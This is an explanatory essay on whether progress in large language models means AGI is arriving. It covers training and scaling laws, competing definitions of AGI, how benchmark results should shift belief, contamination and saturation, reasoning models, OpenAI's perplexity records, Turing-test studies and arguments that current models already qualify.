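# Does Progress in Large Language Models Mean That Artificial General Intelligence Is Arriving?

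## What is being claimed, and how evidence bears on it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system with human breadth and level of ability, though people define it in quite different ways. Some researchers and company leaders believe that LLMs already are AGI or soon will be, and that their arrival is a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reported that OpenAI had suggested its new model GPT-6 Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. He noted that AI met some older definitions several years ago, while others require faculties that AI systems still lack.

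### How an LLM is made and used

Text enters and leaves an LLM as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random; models have anywhere from millions to over a trillion of them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training software compares this prediction with the token that did come next, and adjusts the parameters so that the true token would have had a higher probability. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write it, the quantity to maximise is

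$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, the $k$ tokens before it are the context, and $\Theta$ stands for all the parameters. To take invented figures, a model that gave the true token a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 at that position, and a model that gave it 0.01 loses about 4.6 (these are natural logarithms). Being confidently wrong is expensive.

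Developers can use trillions of tokens because nobody has to label the text, which already contains the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model can better predict the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program if its parameters capture something about chemistry or programming. Van Duijn and colleagues count world knowledge and relations between concepts among the things a model acquires this way.

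A pretrained model continues text, which does not by itself make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people judging which answer is better or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks, which cost less and are less open to dispute.

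A trained model can also use more computation when answering a question (test-time compute). Reasoning models use it to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training stages and test-time compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

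The last component is the harness, the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, such as a web search or a piece of code, keeps notes, and repeatedly feeds the results back to the model until the task is done. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic LLM, one that acts as well as talks, as an LLM plus a harness. A score on a test with tools therefore measures the model and harness together, and attributing the result to the model requires a further argument.

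### Where the term AGI came from, and five ways to define it

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how nanotechnology and AI could upset the military balance. He meant AI systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation.

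The term spread by a different route. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI at or beyond human level, provisionally titled "Real AI". He asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

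In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term caught on partly because researchers thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Gubrud's AGI could run a mine, but Mitchell says the common definitions dropped physical work because robots kept struggling to handle objects. They came to cover only cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

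Present definitions fall into five families, according to what they count as the achievement:

- Behaviour: the system does a wide range of tasks about as well as people do, whatever goes on inside it. Google DeepMind's scale of 2023, which runs from "emerging" to "superhuman" AGI, is of this kind.
- A profile of abilities: the system matches people on each of a list of mental faculties, as in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).
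- Efficiency of learning: the system picks up unfamiliar skills from little experience, which is the standard of the researcher François Chollet.
- Economic work: OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Effect on the world: the system changes society as much as farming or industry did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces this idea, under the name transformative AI, to Holden Karnofsky in 2016.

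A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a sample claim against several kinds of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper groups definitions somewhat differently from the grouping above and has no category for effects on the world. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on profile and learning efficiency did not, and the result for the economic definition was inconclusive because there was too little evidence that the systems replace labour. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date. The disagreement among definitions is harder to dismiss, because better systems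 do not by themselves settle which achievement should count as AGI.

Some researchers would drop the term "artificial general intelligence". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different problems need different abilities and some abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

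### Three claims that often travel together

The claim about LLMs and AGI is really three:

- The present-system claim: some existing system already qualifies as AGI.
- The trend claim: continued progress of the present kind will produce a system that qualifies.
- The impact claim: the effect on the world will match that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Each claim can be true without the others. But if the present-system claim and the trend claim use the same definition of AGI, and a system already meets it, there is nothing left to predict. The two claims are distinct when the trend claim uses a stricter standard, as it often does in practice. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks that LLMs were general as soon as they had language. A reader could accept that and still doubt that more training of the same sort will ever meet the standard of Joscha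 Bach, another researcher in the article, who expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from far less reading. A general system could also exist for years without much impact if it were barely articulate, as Agüera y Arcas says the first LLMs were.

Suppose that no present system qualifies, and that steady progress produces one that does in 2035, but it costs more per task than the people it would replace. The trend claim would be true, but firms would have little reason to use the system. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, a 2025 Science News article, makes the related point that a tool's usefulness depends on its price as well as its quality.

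The impact claim could be true without a general system. A set of specialised programs, one for designing drugs, one for writing software and one for running warehouses, could in principle transform an economy. A high score for general ability also doesn't show that such a change is coming. *A Definition of AGI* states that its measure of cognitive abilities does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

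### How a test result should move belief

Most of the evidence for these claims consists of test results, and impressive results are easy to over-read. Bayes' rule gives the size of the step that a result justifies. In its odds form it is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the system is general})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the system is not general})}$$

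The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if the system is general, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the result should not change our belief about whether the system is general, however hard the test looks.

Suppose someone puts the odds that a certain model is general at 1 to 4, a probability of 20% (all figures here are invented). A model that isn't general might still score well on a test because its developers trained it on similar tasks. On a test of a familiar type, a general model passes with probability 0.9 and a non-general model with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a pass moves the odds to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. On a test of unfamiliar problems, a general model still passes with probability 0.9, but a non-general model passes with probability only 0.1. The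 ratio is 9, so a pass moves the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%. A general model is equally likely to pass either test, so the difference comes entirely from how likely a non-general model is to pass.

Failing a test is also evidence. With the same figures, failing the familiar test would lower the probability from 20% to about 6%, and failing the unfamiliar one to about 3%.

Passing many weak tests is strong evidence only if the tests are largely independent. Treating ten passes on familiar tests as independent and multiplying their evidence together would raise a probability of 20% to about 94%. But if the model passes all ten because its training covered all ten, the later passes add almost nothing. Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that shared data can make evidence look independent when it isn't.

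Reynolds also shows that a single score can fit several descriptions of a model's ability. Success on a set of legal questions might reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions from a supplied text, or recognition of patterns from familiar sources. All three predict the same marks on the test, but different results when a client needs a memo that rests on current law. Vendors had advertised legal research tools as free of fabricated content because of how the tools worked, but a later evaluation that Reynolds cites found fabrications on more than 17% of queries.

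### Contamination, saturation and jaggedness

Three recurring problems make likelihood ratios smaller than they look. One is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), developers collecting training data from the web may pick up the test's own files, blog posts and worked solutions that discuss the questions, or practice material in the same format. Some developers, it says, also include test items on purpose to raise their scores. Filters that remove exact copies can miss paraphrases.

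Researchers disagree about how much contamination matters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, points to an experiment in which some commercial models could supply wrong answer options that the researchers had masked in multiple-choice tests. That is hard to explain unless the models had seen the tests. The paper also cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination, and concludes that evaluators can rarely rule it out. By contrast, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared how 47 publicly released models did on original questions and on paraphrases of them. It found that contamination raised scores for all the models but seldom changed which model scored higher. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but it supports the present-system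 claim much less, because that claim depends on absolute scores, which contamination inflates.

Saturation sets in when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ as an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. Far up the curve, the step from four units above the difficulty to five moves the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A flat line near the top of a chart can therefore hide continued progress, and a near-perfect score cannot show how far beyond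 the test a system reaches. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination makes this worse, since easy questions circulate more widely and are likelier to leak, which leaves most of the useful signal in the few hardest items.

A model's abilities are jagged when it is expert at some tasks but poor at others that people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, describes systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. A familiar example from that period was a model that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Particular failures like this may disappear with the next model, but jaggedness poses a more general problem for interpreting test results. People who do well on one sort of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so an examiner can test a law graduate on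 a few subjects and infer that the graduate has other abilities too. Without evidence that a model's abilities are correlated in the same way, a pass on the bar exam supports a narrower conclusion about the model than about the graduate.

### The cases

Ten cases follow. Four bear mainly on the present-system claim: the argument that today's models already qualify, two attempts to score general intelligence, the ARC puzzles (visual problems meant to require learning something new), and the announcements around GPT-6 Astra. Three bear on the trend claim: the record of gains from more training compute, the limits that critics attribute to the architecture, and the use of AI systems to help build AI, which also bears on how large the impact might be. Mathematics, including the Riemann Hypothesis, provides evidence about both present ability and the trend. Measurements of how long a task AI can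 finish, and how much paid work it can do, connect the trend claim to the impact claim. The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions tests the impact claim directly.

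## What more training compute has bought, from GPT-3 to the reasoning models

One long-standing argument for the trend claim is that enough computation should eventually produce AGI, because a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computation to train it, and its abilities improve as the error falls. The argument fails if either relationship stops holding. Even if both hold, each further improvement could cost so much more than the last that nobody can pay for it.

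### How loss falls with compute

The error here is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over text it has not trained on. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens needs about $C = 6ND$ FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

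In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of model size over many orders of magnitude. They advised a developer with ten times the budget to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised that advice after training more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with

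$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss at the end of training. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text can continue in more than one reasonable way. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. $A$ and $B$ scale the penalties, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The sum of the two penalties is the reducible loss.

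On a fixed budget, a larger model means fewer training tokens. The best split is the one where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Along that line both penalties shrink at the same rate as the budget grows:

$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded values, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the exponent is about 0.154. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since $10^{-0.154} \approx 0.70$. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute ($2^{1/0.154}$).

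Those constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the loss of 245 of the original models from the colours of the dots in a published chart, excluded five outliers and refitted the formula. The original team then confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another set of values, using results from a different collection of web text and requiring the two exponents to be equal. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

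| Fit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 34% | about 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 33% | about 51 times |

The corrected law predicts larger gains from scaling than the original did, but each halving of the reducible loss still takes about fifty times as much compute as the one before. Outside estimates, which OpenAI has not confirmed, put GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, some 65 times that of GPT-3. Under the corrected law, that increase cuts the reducible loss by a little more than half. If the compute used to train the largest models grows four- or fivefold a year, as it has for most of the past decade, each halving takes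 about two and a half years.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. With the refitted constants, Gopher's penalties are about 0.05 for size and 0.13 for text, so it was limited more by its training text than by its size. Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the advice to grow model and text together is robust.

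The formula is less reliable as a forecast. It described the full set of Hoffmann's runs well, but when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) refitted it to only the runs that used less compute and then predicted the rest, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. This matters because the argument for AGI depends on extending the curve far beyond any run done so far.

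### From loss to abilities

The gains look tiny when measured as prediction. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower it to about 1.92. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%. The formula can't be used to translate that change into an ability such as writing a working program.

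*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected cases in which abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy jumped at about 13 billion parameters. If important abilities arrive this way, researchers can't tell from a smooth loss curve when or whether they will appear.

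Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came largely from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 gives a correct answer about 0.1% of the time. That rises to 11% at 0.8 per token, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden jump in the final score. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, and that many of the jumps smoothed out when they gave partial credit.

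This is a good objection to the idea that something qualitatively new happens inside a model at a certain size, but it helps much less with forecasting. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits correct is still wrong, so people often care about the all-or-nothing score. To predict that score, a forecaster needs to know how accurate each step will be at a given loss and how many steps the task has. Nobody knows either number for a task no model has yet managed, such as running a research project.

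OpenAI has more data on this than most, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026) that it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### The limits of text, and GPT-4.5

Following Hoffmann's advice uses up text quickly, because the best split of compute between model size and training text requires about 20 tokens per parameter. The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train one model of 15 trillion parameters, using about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, over a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4.

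The limit is closer than that suggests, because developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to serve to millions of users. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating the same text for up to about four passes worked almost as well as using fresh text, but that further passes eventually added nothing.

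GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, became the test case for larger-scale pretraining. OpenAI called it its largest model so far and charged developers many times as much for it as for the earlier GPT-4o. Reviewers liked its prose and general knowledge, but many found the improvement small for the price. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, up from roughly 10% for GPT-4o. But the company's small reasoning model o3-mini had scored 87.3% on the same problems.

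### Reasoning models and what they cost

The reasoning models came from a different kind of training. OpenAI keeps its models' family tree secret, but the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a best guess. According to this guess, around 2023 and 2024 OpenAI began to take base models (models that have only been pretrained) and train them further on problems that software can grade, along with high-quality examples. The prototype was o1-preview, released in September 2024, followed by o1 and later o3.

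OpenAI's first report on o1 also measured the effect of test-time compute. The model solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The gain from each added attempt shrank quickly. The first 9 points took 64 times as much computation as a single attempt, and the next 10 multiplied that by about 16.

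OpenAI published charts plotting o1's accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used at test time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from these charts that reinforcement learning needed about twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as test-time compute did for the same gain. Reinforcement learning would therefore need a ten-thousandfold increase to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. Ord argued that the early gains were cheap because reinforcement learning was at first a tiny part of the training bill. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole bill several times larger. Test-time compute adds less to the training bill, but the user pays for it again with every question.

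Ord's estimate is based on a few published charts for one early model and one kind of problem, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. His general worry about cost is stronger. The best reply to it is that the price of any fixed level of performance falls fast. Cottier and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark. A method that is too expensive at the frontier this year may therefore be affordable next year. But Ord was concerned with the cost of the next advance at the frontier, which these price drops don't reduce.

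### The measured trend

Epoch AI also maintains the Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number using the S-shaped model of difficulty and capability described earlier. Putting easy and hard tests on one scale makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, o1 scored 142.7 that December, and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by only 6 points a year.

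In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the turn to reinforcement learning. By one measure, the length of tasks AI can finish also began growing faster that year. The timing is consistent with the new methods causing the acceleration, but the comparison of 14 points with 6 probably overstates their effect, because developers had less reason to put their best work into models without reasoning once reasoning models were performing better.

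The trend also depends on the index's scale, which comes from the benchmarks themselves. A straight line therefore shows steady progress on tests of the kind included, but we can't infer from it how many points remain before a system meets any particular definition of AGI. The index has risen by a steady 14 points a year while computing budgets have multiplied each year, which is roughly what a law of diminishing returns would predict.

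### OpenAI's record of its base models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the first long public record of pretraining at a leading company. Pachocki reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's base models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training.

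GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.97, because they were measured on code, which is more predictable than general text. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes that companies agree not to pass certain levels until they can monitor such models better.

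In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Yet GPT-5.2 was far stronger than GPT-4. It scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. If the graph is right, ability rose a lot while the base model's loss hardly fell. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness of the measure, since chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

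The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph does not correct for this. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total, and a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens. A model that predicts the passage exactly as well now has a loss of 1.01 per token. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is such an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out text.

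Pretraining then began to improve again. Mowshowitz dates the change to GPT-5.3 and describes the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as huge. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. But the graph plots loss against time, and Pachocki gives no figures for compute. Better data or methods could have lowered the loss as much as more compute would, so the graph shows that pretraining is still improving but doesn't test the scaling law.

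The size of the improvement depends on the floor $E$, which OpenAI says it does not know. If the floor for this code were 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 37% of the reducible loss and take about 13 times the compute under the refitted law. If the floor were 0.7, the same step would remove 71% and take over 1,000 times the compute. Both floors are invented, and the law was fitted to a different kind of text. This dependence on the floor is why Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach it. It also means that the same graph can fit quite different accounts of how much progress remains.

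Other companies' figures would help, but most companies use other tokenizers and cannot see OpenAI's code. Microsoft did test its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text instead, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. Google DeepMind researchers also cautioned that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

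### Whether researchers think scaling is enough

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the best-known survey on the question in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure does not precisely measure opinion in the field, but it does show that the trend claim was a minority view among a sizeable group of people who work on AI.

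How later results bear on that judgement depends on what respondents meant by "current approaches". OpenAI had released o1-preview only half a year before the report appeared, and a respondent could have meant either larger pretraining runs alone or pretraining combined with reinforcement learning and test-time compute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, has argued for the narrower point. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law, and that the trend had already begun to fade, citing Meta's Llama 4 and the lukewarm reception of GPT-5.

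The years from 2023 to 2025 fit Marcus's account of pretraining reasonably well. The drop in OpenAI's base-model loss in 2026 does not, unless it came from something other than scale. Overall capability, as measured by the Capabilities Index, has kept rising at a steady rate since the survey, which counts against anyone who expected an early stall. Most of the 76% need not have expected one, because they were asked about AGI. A respondent who thinks AGI requires learning from experience after training, or a different architecture, could have predicted all of these gains and given the same answer.

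## The argument that today's models already qualify

The AAAI survey asked whether scaling would eventually lead to AGI. Since 2023, some researchers have argued, with growing confidence, that existing LLMs are already AGI. Most of the dispute is about how much a system's behaviour can prove.

### From "sparks" to "already here"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. The standard benchmarks might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the team relied mainly on unusual tasks of its own. They asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile, and to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. The drawing was recognisable, although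 the version they tested could handle only text. When they removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to restore it, GPT-4 put it back on the head.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper from Microsoft Research, concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete version of AGI. The paper compared GPT-4 with a 1994 definition of intelligence by a group of psychologists, which includes planning and learning from experience. It conceded that GPT-4 planned badly and could not learn from experience after training. When GPT-4 had to answer at once, it got only 58% of sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right, though it did far better when it wrote out the steps. The paper also called its own approach subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the work on the same system, because OpenAI released a different version. A collection of striking examples also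 doesn't show how often a model succeeds.

Later that year Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, claimed that LLMs had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for very different calculations. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that LLMs are similarly general because, unlike even the best chess program, they can discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages and attempt tasks their designers never thought of, given only a description or a few examples in the prompt.

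Their claim covers information tasks that can be posed and answered in words and have measurable results. That leaves out repairing a boiler and much of managing a team. They accepted that passing a bar exam doesn't make a model a qualified lawyer, since developers may have tuned it to that kind of exam. But they rejected what they called prescriptive criticism, the demand that a system be built in a particular way before it can count as AGI. They wrote that passing a good test should be enough, and that someone should improve the test if it isn't.

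### What the Turing test measured

The most famous test of this kind is Alan Turing's, proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, first tried a simple version in which participants had one conversation partner and five minutes to decide whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

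Jones and Bergen (2025) then used Turing's three-party design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, knowing that one is a machine, and must then pick out the human. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time. The participants were UC San Diego students and paid online volunteers. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports nearly 500 participants across all the experiments and mentions a replication with 15-minute conversations. Some models received a persona prompt telling them to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

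| System | Picked as the human, with persona | Picked as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the real person. This result doesn't measure intelligence. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its parameters, and GPT-4o, which can write programs and summarise legal documents, did slightly worse than ELIZA, which can do neither. Benjamin Bergen himself says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won partly by making the mistakes a person would make. The earlier study also found that style and social manner mattered more than what people usually mean by intelligence.

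The result is evidence against the idea that an ordinary person will recognize an LLM within minutes. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without a persona, because interrogators identified it correctly only 64% of the time. But a model trained on a vast amount of human conversation could probably do this without being generally intelligent, so the result is only weak evidence that it is.

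### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, mention Turing's test but rest their case on much more. Their essay, an invited comment in *Nature*, is the most careful statement of the present-system claim so far. Two of the four authors, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, work in philosophy, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test) is a linguist. The argument runs roughly as follows:

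1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. It also requires depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases: people have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not.
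2. General intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every domain, because no individual person has either. Nor does it require a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond the human range.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. Frontier LLMs show at least as much breadth and depth as we would demand of a person.

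It follows that if individual people have general intelligence, current LLMs have it too.

In an account of the essay for the University of California, Johnson lists three levels of evidence for the claim about what LLMs can do. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think LLMs have reached the first two, and that the third is too much to ask because very few people reach it. Models have improved a lot since February 2026, so this premise is easier to defend now. The definition and the rule for judging machines are more controversial.

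The essay also answers several objections, including the claim that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence. In the comments at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that if the standard is almost everything cognitive that humans can do, and controlling a body is partly cognitive, then the alien might be intelligent and still not meet the standard. Chen and colleagues could fall back on "almost all", or say that motor skill isn't cognitive. Either reply works, but each involves choosing which abilities the standard includes.

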